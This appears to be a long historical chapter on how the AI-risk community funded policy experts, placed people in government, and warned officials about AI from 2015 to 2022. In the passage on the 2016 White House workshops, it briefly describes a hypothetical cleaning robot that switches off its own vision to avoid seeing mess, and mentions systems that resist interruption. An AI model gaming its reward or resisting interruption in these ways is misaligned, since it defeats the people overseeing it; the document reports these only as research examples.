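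## Training experts and placing them in government, 2017 to 2022

Open Philanthropy spent more than $100 million on people who might one day advise governments about AI, while its staff still doubted that anyone knew which laws to ask for. Most of the money went to a think tank in Washington, and smaller sums went to a research group in Oxford and to fellowships in government offices. Funding these people and groups was the community's main alternative to advocacy. By the end of 2022, several people from the think tank had worked in the White House, and the American government had adopted strict controls on selling advanced chips to China, a policy close to the think tank's research.

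### Dafoe's group at Oxford

Allan Dafoe's programme at FHI, which later became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), started from a list of research questions that he drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018 as the research agenda *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). He wrote that experts expected AI to become superhuman in strategically important fields within decades. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said that "almost a dozen of us" were working on governing AI.

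GovAI had seven core researchers and 16 affiliates in 2019. More than 250 people applied for its first fellowship that year, and five got places. Plenty of beginners wanted to enter the field, so the shortage of people that Muehlhauser described was probably a shortage of experienced people. The group remained cheap to run. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry.

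In an essay also called *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argued that this kind of research is useful if it builds up assets that later help somebody such as a general, a chief executive or a head of state to make an important decision well. One asset is a written answer to a question, which is what a funder of vaccine research pays for. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay elsewhere, in making researchers more competent, giving prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risk, and providing junior staff with training and jobs.

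He illustrated this with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But when governments tried to bring the bomb under international control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that nobody could have predicted, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personality of the American negotiator. Dafoe concluded that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", but that the attempt would still teach people a lot and that the world would need experts whom the people in power already trusted.

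Flynn had advised waiting in 2017 because he expected research to produce recommendations. Dafoe expected early recommendations to be wrong, which is a more durable reason not to draft laws because no research result would end the wait. A field that judges itself by its own growth could grow for decades without asking a government for anything. The story of Wells also supports early warnings. He had no plan a government could have adopted and no access to ministers, but he described the danger in public, and his description was still useful 30 years later.

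GovAI had some evidence that the public would listen. In 2019 it published a survey of 2,000 Americans. An overwhelming majority thought AI should be carefully managed, although they disagreed about how to regulate particular uses. The finding could have supported a public campaign, but GovAI's researchers used it for academic papers and a report for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

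### A security think tank in Washington

Open Philanthropy's largest grant to people whom officials already trusted was the $55 million that started the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown in January 2019. Jason Matheny, its first director, had run the US intelligence services' research agency. His founding team included a former CIA China analyst and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control. Helen Toner was director of strategy.

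Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) gives the reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who argued in a report called *Technology Roulette* that security officials were too focused on staying ahead technologically. Superiority doesn't prevent accidents or what he called emergent effects, such as the slide into the First World War, which no single country's weapons explain. Open Philanthropy thought that pursuing superiority could make both dangers much worse, and it hoped that CSET would teach officials to worry about them.

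Open Philanthropy also worried that the new centre, by drawing attention to the connection between AI and security, could bring on "premature regulatory attention". It accepted this risk because it believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It put particular trust in Matheny, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and it gave $38.9 million more in August, which brought the total to almost $102 million, more than thirty times what it had given GovAI.

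The rest of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance followed a similar pattern. In 2020 it listed the 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly to influence AI governance, and estimated that 22 went almost entirely to that purpose. Ten of the 22 supported think tanks that advise on security or foreign policy, including CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center. Others paid for scholarships and for academics at Yale, Stanford and MIT. FLI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were the only recipients known for campaigning, and Open Philanthropy attributed less than 35% of each FLI grant to AI governance.

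Open Philanthropy wanted people to know how hard it is to be sure that advanced AI is safe. It used a few of these grants to pay Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and the consultancy WestExec to write about this problem. Officials could take this problem seriously without believing in superintelligence.

### From research careers to government careers

80,000 Hours also changed its advice to readers over these years. In 2017 it published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at FHI. Brundage described four kinds of work: research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruiting others. He recommended research to people with the right background, because there was only a "limited set of good proposals" to advocate. He expected it to take years for implementing long-term policies to become as important as developing them,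 and thought advocacy might eventually be critical.

Brundage also warned readers that they could do harm. They could make an arms race more likely by spreading the idea that AI gives a country an advantage over its rivals without saying enough about cooperation, or they could discredit the field with sensational claims. Both warnings concern how to speak to governments, so a careful person could follow them and still speak. In the same guide he gave reasons to hurry: policies take a long time to carry out, and some questions are easier to settle before powerful interests have formed around them.

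In January 2019, the month of CSET's first grant, 80,000 Hours began advising Americans to pursue careers in Washington. After interviewing senior officials, congressional aides and researchers at AI companies, it concluded that there was "room for hundreds of people" to build expertise and credentials for jobs that might one day let them work on the most important parts of AI policy. It called this a high-risk career because many who tried it would achieve little.

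80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), now online in a version revised in 2023, explains the figure. 80,000 Hours thought that at least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI, and that it would be good for each to have someone who understood the subject. If each entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, that requires about 200 entrants. The calculation doesn't address what they should do once they are in those posts. Federal employees told the charity that they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by starting useful ones, which is some reason to want informed people in government even if they bring no proposals.

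Around 2021 the charity was still warning newcomers not to push for specific measures in their first few years, because it is easy to make things worse by accident. It cited the unilateralist's curse as an example. It told them to spend that time learning the subject, meeting people and finding out how government works. That advice makes sense for a 24-year-old in a first job, but most of the people who followed it in 2019 or later would still have been junior when ChatGPT appeared.

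### The fellowships

In 2021 Open Philanthropy began placing people itself. Its Technology Policy Fellowship trained applicants, helped them find a host in Washington and covered the cost for six or twelve months, with possible renewal. Open Philanthropy told applicants it would look for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist priorities and a talent for policy work. It hoped some fellows would stay in policy afterwards, and it set no goal for any law or decision they should influence.

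The first 15 fellows started in the summer of 2022, ten of them in AI and five in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on the programme that year, including grants to some of the hosts, or about $191,000 per fellow. Only three of the ten AI fellows worked in government. One went to the federal cybersecurity agency, one to a Senate subcommittee on space and science, and one to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where he also supported the Senate's AI caucus. The other seven went to think tanks.

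None of the fellows' biographies that Open Philanthropy published lists catastrophic risk from AI as the fellow's subject. One fellow came from CSER and another had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so some of them knew the arguments. Others had worked on algorithmic fairness, computer science education or government purchasing. The biographies show how the programme presented itself to Washington, though not what the fellows said to senators.

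Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at GovAI and CSET, founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service with Joan Gass to continue this kind of placement. According to Longterm Wiki, the institute has placed more than 150 people over three years. Nearly all of those placements came after 2022, as did attacks on the fellowships in the press.

### Britain

The British effort was much smaller, and those involved were more willing to name the danger and say what they wanted. In 2017, CSER researchers sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into AI and supported a group of Cambridge students who set up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. Such groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers that can hold meetings and invite experts but can't change a law or summon a minister. This one dealt with short-term thinking in politics generally, so it divided its attention between AI and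 other issues such as climate change and pandemics.

At least one person had a list of measures early on. In 2019 weeatquince, who later challenged Muehlhauser's claim that useful goals were hard to find, wrote notes before starting work on policy for future generations. The notes drew on British nuclear safety regulation and covered only steps that one country could take without a treaty. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety* suggests using them "if opportunities arise to engage sympathetic policy makers". But weeatquince (2022) posted them only in December 2022, as an unpolished draft, so for three years people who said that there was nothing to ask for could not criticise or improve the list.

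The clearest British request came in June 2021 in *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, founders of what became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, wrote it with Toby Ord of FHI. GovAI lists Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung of its own staff and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge as contributors to the AI chapter. *Future Proof* recommended that the government keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, follow progress in AI more closely and bring in more technical experts. None of these steps seems likely to start a race, and a later government could reverse them all.

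CLTR announced its first two hires beyond the founders only in December 2021. One was Whittlestone, who would lead the "development of, and advocacy for" its recommendations on AI, according to CLTR (2021). Anderljung spent much of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, where he advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* page. He had helped to write a public report about extreme risks, and a year later officials let him work on AI policy inside government. One secondment is weak evidence, but it counts against the fear that anyone who spoke openly about catastrophe would lose access. The government's national AI strategy, published three months after *Future Proof*, also mentioned long-term risk from AGI, though many other people had advised on it.

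### From chip research to export controls

CSET's best-known work was about computer chips. Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and using older ones is far slower and more expensive. Very few companies can make the newest chips, and they all depend on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had feared that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could be built without rare materials or large equipment for inspectors to look for. Advanced chips partly solve this problem, because they are physical objects that can be counted and are hard to make in secret.

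In April 2020 Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, both then at CSET, published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* with the Brookings Institution. Less than three years earlier, Flynn had reported a consensus against premature proposals. He and Khan now proposed that the United States and its allies stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips but continue selling it the chips themselves. China would then have to keep buying them, and the democracies could refuse sales for purposes they objected to.

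Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021 to take a senior post on technology and national security. Khan and two other CSET fellows, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, also went to work there. Matheny left in the summer of 2022 to run RAND. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

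Any claim that CSET caused the controls is an inference, because the public record covers the papers, the appointments and the rule but not what these officials said to one another. The inference rests on the fact that people who had studied this exact question held posts in the offices that dealt with it. But the policy also had other origins. Before Khan and Flynn published their paper, the Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its best machines to China. A national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended in March 2021 that the United States stay two generations ahead of China in chips. Matheny was a member of the commission, but so were executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

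The rule also went beyond what Khan and Flynn had proposed, because it cut off the best chips as well as the machines used to make them. CSET probably helped officials see which products mattered most for AI and made the controls more precise. The government would probably have imposed some controls without CSET, since both parties in Washington already wanted to slow China down.

### Why people who feared a race supported the controls

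Not everyone in the community supported export controls. In 2019 Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer of GovAI wrote that the controls were a poor tool for technologies like AI unless governments used them carefully, and "a niche one" at best. Open Philanthropy had founded CSET partly because it thought Washington cared too much about superiority. The 2022 controls were an attempt to preserve that superiority. The government justified them by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, and did not mention the danger of losing control of AI.

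There is still a reasonable argument for chip controls, which the race model of Armstrong and colleagues illustrates. In that model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If chip controls only widen the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6, because a larger lead lets the leader take more care. But if they also raise enmity to 0.75, safety falls back to 0.4, and any further increase in enmity makes a disaster more likely than it was before the controls. The controls therefore help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

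Supporters could reasonably expect the controls to have a large effect on the lead, since China had no substitute for the Dutch machines. Critics could argue that the controls increased enmity. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and it now had a strong reason to build its own chip industry and to regard AI as a contest between nations. The model also assumes that the leader uses its lead to work on safety. American companies had no obligation to do so, and the rule did not slow them down.

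A less flattering explanation is that CSET, as a Washington think tank, had to be useful to security officials to earn their trust, and those officials wanted advice on competing with China. Many of its staff came from the security world and had never belonged to the AI risk community. The controls were also one of the few measures related to advanced AI that the American government was already willing to adopt, so people looking for influence would have been drawn to them.

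### Results by the end of 2022

After about five years, the strategy had put a handful of people close to important decisions. Khan, Buchanan and Chhabra were working on technology at the White House, and three AI fellows had been in Congress or a federal agency for about six months. Matheny ran one of the largest policy research organisations in the United States, and Anderljung had worked inside the British government. This was respectable access for roughly $100 million, especially as many of the people trained with that money were still early in their careers.

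They had used that access mainly to discuss subjects other than the AI risks they feared most. Toner and Jeffrey Ding, a GovAI researcher, testified to Congress in 2019 about the development of AI in China. CSET published a 2021 paper on AI accidents, by Zachary Arnold and Toner, and a series explaining basic problems in AI safety. These publications came closer to the community's main fears, but CSET was far better known in Washington for its work on chips and China. *Future Proof* was the main exception, and it came from outside government.

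Researchers were also becoming less reluctant to make specific proposals before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022 GovAI announced a new policy team, saying the field needed "more rigorous work" on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. One of the team's first subjects would be whether controlling computing power was a good way to govern AI. The team also planned to do some advocacy, but expected to "lean heavily on other actors for that".

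## What governments did when they were warned, 2015 to 2022

While the AI risk community was training future advisers, a few people told officials directly that AI might endanger humanity. Before 2023, an American president, a group of state governors, diplomats from more than 65 countries and two committees of the British Parliament all heard some version of the warning. Most of them listened, and some recommended research or set up a small office, but none of these warnings led to a law against the danger. This suggests that a lack of warnings was not the only reason governments said little about catastrophic risk.

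### Musk and President Obama, 2015

Musk says he met Barack Obama alone only once during Obama's presidency and used the meeting to talk about AI. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*, quotes a tweet in which Musk claimed he had gone "to encourage AI regulation" and had not promoted Tesla or SpaceX. Musk repeated the story in court in April 2026, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). TelecomLive's *Elon Musk’s testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial* adds that Musk spent an hour on the subject, and that Obama thought AI was not yet capable enough to seem frighteningly smart. Musk has also said that Obama understood the danger. These accounts are compatible, because a president can accept that a technology may become dangerous and still see no reason to act yet.

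Almost all of this comes from Musk, who was suing OpenAI and had an interest in showing that he had always cared about safety. Obama confirmed a small part of it. He told *Wired* in October 2016 that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligent machines, as MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) records. He didn't mention a request for regulation. The date of the private meeting is also uncertain. Mollman notes that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, but that may have been a different occasion.

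Obama told Wired that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had directed his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If general AI took three to five decades to arrive, he thought a later generation would see it coming and work out what to do. According to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, he also said that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about the singularity, when machines far surpass human intelligence.

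Musk does not explain in any of these accounts what he wanted the regulation to require. In June 2015 he and Altman agreed to hold back their letter on regulation until OpenAI was running, so he may not yet have published any proposed rules when he asked the president for regulation.

### Bostrom and Tegmark at the United Nations, 2015

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at UN headquarters in New York. The event was mainly about national plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. Georgia's delegation organised it with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, because Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's help. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) reports 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

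Bostrom's talk covered the risks that AI and other future technologies pose to national and international security, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). Gizmodo reported a special discussion of superintelligence. UNICRI's own summary mentioned possible future AI in general terms, but the one danger it described in any detail was that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear materials. UNICRI fitted the warning into work it was already doing on that problem.

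The Future of Humanity Institute said the briefing was aimed at "enhancing awareness" of what AI could do and was likely to be able to do later. By that standard it had some success. Two months later the Georgian ambassador, who chaired a group of states interested in these risks, called for more international awareness of AI in similar words. In October 2016 UNICRI held another discussion, this time with a speaker from a technology company, and planned a Centre on AI and Robotics to collect knowledge and inform policymakers (UNICRI, 2016). Before the centre opened in The Hague, IBTimes UK's *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute* called it the first United Nations centre focused on AI.

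The event is also some evidence against the fear that warnings would start a race. Officials concerned with weapons of mass destruction heard about superintelligence from two of its best-known theorists, and no government seems to have started an AGI programme as a result. The evidence is only mild, because diplomats who plan for chemical accidents and smuggled uranium don't usually decide what their countries spend on computer science.

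### The White House considers general AI, 2016

The best-documented case began in May 2016, when the White House science office announced a series of public workshops on AI. It asked for written comments in June and received 161. More than 2,000 people attended the five workshops, including one on safety and control in Pittsburgh. Dario Amodei spoke there about a paper he had written with colleagues at Google and elsewhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a cleaning robot to explain how AI can go wrong. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, might switch off its own vision. The Future of Life Institute noted that many speakers at the first two workshops wanted officials to concentrate on short-term concerns before AGI.

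The community's leading organisations sent comments, and MIRI published excerpts from them. Bostrom, writing for FHI, proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to build a system that doesn't resist interruption and how to supervise a system when people can check only a little of what it does. Aguirre, for FLI, asked for more public money for safety research, because companies and most academics had little reason to pay for it. Huw Price of Cambridge quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who estimated that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain".

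When the American government asked what to do, Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about extinction, gave the clearest advice about regulation. He suggested that policymakers offer AI developers incentives to work together, perhaps across companies and countries, to discourage race dynamics. But because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI, and the technology could save lives, he wrote that "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space."

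Mainstream computer scientists were more doubtful about the danger. Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, said most of them were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. He still called AI safety research urgent, and thought government should consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings to keep people in control. Sven Koenig, writing for another professional group, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. The United States Chamber of Commerce called rogue AI a hypothetical fear based on a misunderstanding.

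Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, urged officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms, and quoted FLI in support. FLI had written that the best way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up wisdom by funding safety research, rather than impede technology. This mild language also suited people who wanted the government to do very little.

The officials published their conclusions on 12 October 2016 in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They had understood the warning and described an intelligence explosion that could leave people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but they gave reasons for setting the warning aside.

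The report said that all the successes so far were in narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and that decades of attempts to turn narrow systems into general ones had made little headway. It said experts in the private sector agreed that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and that the council concurred. In the covering letter, two senior officials called its arrival within 20 years "very unlikely".

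They also argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, they said, the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on longer-term ones. They concluded that concern about superintelligence should "have little impact on current policy".

The expert view was less settled than this suggests. In a footnote the officials gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away. They also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040, then 24 years off. Another source they cited had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip, which is as much a reason to doubt a confident forecast of "decades" as one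 of "soon". But the officials had some excuse for not taking forecasts of "soon" too seriously, and some of the evidence came from researchers connected with FHI and CSER. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh had reviewed 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, and found that most of the forecasters had expected general AI within 20 years.

The two sides may have disagreed less about the odds than about how much preparation the odds justified. Many people would call a 10% chance "very unlikely", so a White House official could have accepted Open Philanthropy's forecast of 10% or more by 2036 and still signed the covering letter. A 10% chance of a technology that might kill everyone would justify a lot of preparation, but the officials did not discuss it in those terms.

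The argument that the same policies are right either way is sound for research, which is useful even if AGI never comes. It is weaker for anything that takes a long time to build, such as a treaty or a team of inspectors. A government would want to start on these early if it expected AGI in 20 years, but could wait if it expected AGI in 100. Still, nobody asked for a treaty, a licensing system or inspectors in the comments that MIRI excerpted. The officials could truthfully report a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time, and MIRI shared that view.

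The officials did adopt some ideas that would have helped a worried government. They recommended that a federal subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report on them to senior officials. One researcher's milestone was a robot as good as a person at all ordinary housework. Another was an algorithm that could learn English-to-Spanish translation and apply that skill to other languages or to poetry. The subcommittee's members came from agencies including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The officials also wanted the government to follow progress abroad and asked companies to tell it when a milestone was near. They foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and monitoring harder.

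MIRI called the result "very promising" and its recommendations on AGI "reasonable". Obama left office three months later, so his staff had little time to carry any of it out.

### Musk and the governors, 2017

Musk made a more specific request in public on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*, and Musk was the guest at the closing session. Rindels reports in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada had invited him to help launch an initiative on energy and transport. Nevada had earlier given Tesla $1.3 billion in incentives to build a battery factory there.

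Musk turned to the dangers of AI when Sandoval asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", according to The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future The World & Technology*. He said governments usually create a regulator only after years of accidents and public anger, which would be too late with AI. Companies had to race, he said, because a competitor that built AI first would crush them. This was in effect the race that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled, and Musk wanted a regulator that could tell all the companies to pause until it was convinced that going on was safe.

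Two governors asked Musk what he wanted them to do. He told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that they should first learn as much as possible. Doug Ducey, an Arizona Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Ducey said that if someone had discovered an odourless, explosive gas, people would have demanded a ban, and there would be no natural gas. He still didn't understand what type of regulation there could be "beyond slow down".

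Musk proposed an ordinary regulatory agency that would first find out what AI companies were doing, because the government did not "even have insight" into it, and then write safety rules. He dismissed the worry that companies would move abroad, which Karnofsky had raised a year earlier, by pointing out that Boeing had not gone to China to escape aviation rules. But earlier in the same session he had given the governors a good argument about lock-in, telling them that regulations "are immortal" and describing old laws that made someone walk ahead of every car with a lantern.

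Hickenlooper told NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that "you could have heard a pin drop" during Musk's warning, and that he had thought about the subject more than anything else from the weekend. He suggested that governors of both parties work through possible solutions together. But the threat he described was an attack that cut off a city's electricity or water, which is easier to imagine than a machine nobody can correct. NPR (2017) also reported that other politicians doubted whether it was wise to regulate a technology still in development, and some critics thought Musk was mainly promoting his brand.

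Musk's other business in Providence can't have helped his case. He met several governors privately, and CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reported that they talked about whether Tesla could sell cars directly to the public. Tesla had asked for the meeting with the governor of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that the company said blocked it from selling there. Three weeks later Musk was again saying that governments should study AI, according to Korosec's *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

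The warning made little lasting impression on most of the governors who heard it. In 2025 reporters contacted nearly 20 of them. According to NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia gave a detailed account. He recalled that Musk had been "very, very dark" about AI and had scared a lot of the governors. Others remembered the session but had found it unremarkable. Memories fade over eight years, and no state governor could have created a national regulator, but the governors could have pursued Hickenlooper's idea of a joint effort, which seems to have gone no further.

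### Two inquiries in the British Parliament, 2016 to 2018

In Britain, FHI and CSER both gave evidence to an inquiry into robotics and AI by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its own. It thought it was too soon to regulate the whole sector but wanted careful study of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. Most of the report's detailed discussion was about whether systems work as intended, whether anyone can explain their decisions, and who is liable when they fail.

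The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission could have given the community somewhere to bring its concerns year after year. In November 2017 the government instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose first reviews covered online targeting and biased algorithms.

A House of Lords committee then held a broader inquiry, asking witnesses how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. FHI and CSER researchers used the question to raise their worries about AGI, but most of the other written submissions, of which there were more than 200, had different concerns. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018, concentrated on existing kinds of AI and on the economy. The committee thought general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at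 that stage.

The peers proposed five principles for an AI code. The last was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. They also recommended that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common ethical framework. No such summit took place. Britain hosted the Bletchley meeting four years after that deadline, and its main subject was the dangers of advanced AI.

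The two committees show that Parliament was willing to hear about catastrophic risk. But a select committee can only advise ministers, and it moves on to other subjects once it has reported, so someone else had to keep pressing the government. In 2018 Britain had no organisation like the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which later took on that job.

### Two official documents from 2021

The United States returned to the subject through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired. Several of its members, including Matheny, knew the arguments about long-term risk. Andrew Moore had spoken at the White House workshop on safety and control, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had set up a panel of AI researchers in 2008 on the field's long-term future.

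The commission's final report, in March 2021, addressed the question Congress had asked it, which was how to advance AI for the country's security and defence. The commissioners thought the United States was unprepared to compete in AI, mainly with China, and wanted annual government spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They treated AI safety largely as a matter of whether commanders could rely on their systems, and recommended more testing. One proposal, closer to the community's concerns, was that the United States should affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China.

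The commission included people who knew about AGI, so a lack of warning can't easily explain its priorities. Its mandate was about national strength, and those members served alongside executives and former officials who cared mostly about that.

Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 was more direct. It said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. The government promised to work with defence officials and leading researchers to find out what the public sector could do to reduce catastrophic risks. This was probably the plainest statement about the risk by any major government before ChatGPT, and there are no reports that British ministers were ridiculed for it.

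The promise came without a budget, a deadline or a dedicated office. In July 2022 the government proposed to regulate AI through existing regulators and principles without legal force. It wanted regulators to focus on real, identifiable risks, not hypothetical ones. Most officials would have considered AGI hypothetical, so the regulators had little reason to prepare for it.

Governments did commit to one specific limit on AI. *Future Proof* had recommended in June 2021 that Britain keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The three governments described this as their long-standing policy, so neither *Future Proof* nor the American commission deserves much credit. Still, the promise suggests that governments would accept a limit on AI when it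 could be stated in a sentence and required them to give up little.

### How much these cases prove

The security commission is missing from the table below because it is easier to trace what its members knew than what outsiders told it.

| Occasion | Who gave the warning | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2015 | Musk | Regulation, with no details on record | No regulation |
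| United Nations, 2015 | Bostrom and Tegmark | Awareness | More discussion and a small centre |
| White House, 2016 | MIRI, FHI, FLI and others | Safety research; MIRI opposed broad regulation | Advice to fund research and watch for milestones |
| State governors, 2017 | Musk | An agency that would study AI before regulating it | Some interest, but no agency |
| House of Commons, 2016 | FHI and CSER, among many | Attention to long-term risk | A proposed commission that the government did not create |
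| House of Lords, 2018 | FHI and CSER, among many | Attention to long-term risk | Principles, and a proposed summit that never met |
| British AI strategy, 2021 | *Future Proof* and other advice | Monitoring, expertise and limits on nuclear use | An official acknowledgement and a promise of further work |

Researchers' restraint can't be the only reason governments did so little. White House staff in 2016 could describe the danger accurately and had heard from the people most worried about it. They declined to act mainly because they thought general AI was decades away. A louder campaign might have persuaded them to take a 10% chance more seriously, but they still would have had no chatbot to try for themselves.

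Restraint probably did contribute to the lack of a proposal. In July 2017, Governor Ducey asked what regulation could mean beyond slowing down. Two months later, Flynn reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete policies too early within the community best able to answer him. Officials usually agreed to at least part of a request when it was modest and clear, such as one for research, monitoring or a small centre. FLI had a similar experience in Brussels with the AI Act.

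Seven warnings are too few to show whether governments could have been persuaded. If each warning had an independent 10% chance of leading to a law, the chance that all seven would fail would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so seven failures are quite compatible with the view that patient lobbying works. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of seven failures would be less than 1%. The cases are therefore good evidence that governments were not easy to persuade, but only weak evidence that nobody could have persuaded them. The warnings also weren't really independent, since Musk gave two of them and FHI's people or ideas were behind most of the others.

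Musk was also an odd messenger. He could get an hour with a president, which no researcher at MIRI could have done. But he sold cars, took incentives from at least one of the states he was advising, and had helped found a company that was trying to build AGI. A governor had several reasons to distrust him that were unrelated to AI. A delegation of respected computer scientists might have done better, though in 2016 the largest association of such scientists told the White House that most of its field didn't believe in superintelligence.

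None of the warnings was part of a sustained campaign. Each was closer to a single conversation, a written submission or a report, whereas political campaigns normally return to the same officials many times with evidence, allies and draft laws, and try to make inaction embarrassing. The community's caution also affected what it told officials. MIRI told the White House that it feared human extinction but advised against broad regulation, so the White House's response can't show what it would have done if MIRI had asked it to regulate.

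## How the restraint ended and how it has been judged since

Between December 2022 and May 2023, some of the best-known people in the AI risk community publicly called for AI to slow down or for governments to step in. A few had started to change course before ChatGPT came out. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), noticed that well-connected people were growing anxious about AI. He expected interest to surge and gave up much of his technical work for outreach. Katja Grace spent months that year arguing with people about slowing AI down, and found that they tended to move towards her view.

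### Grace's answers to the reasons for not trying

Grace published her case for trying to slow AI on 22 December 2022, in an essay for AI Impacts. She saw a double standard in how people had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which nobody thought would be easy, yet dismissed slowing AI as hopeless because it would require many people to cooperate. She listed the reasons she had heard for not trying, including some from Alexander's essay that August, and answered most of them.

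| Reason for not trying | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Other countries or less careful companies would win the race | Racing makes sense only if winning is worth the risk of disaster, which is far from obvious |
| Nobody can coordinate the whole world | Stigma, good information and similar national laws can hold people back without a world treaty |
| It would betray friends at AI companies | Those friends don't want to destroy the world either, and people outside the community could do the asking |
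| Too few people will ever believe in the danger | Strangers she talked to often did, and convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders might be enough |
| A delay would last only a few years | Research, politics and public opinion can change a lot in a few years |
| Regulators don't understand advanced AI | Clumsy rules usually slow things down, and slowing AI requires nothing more |
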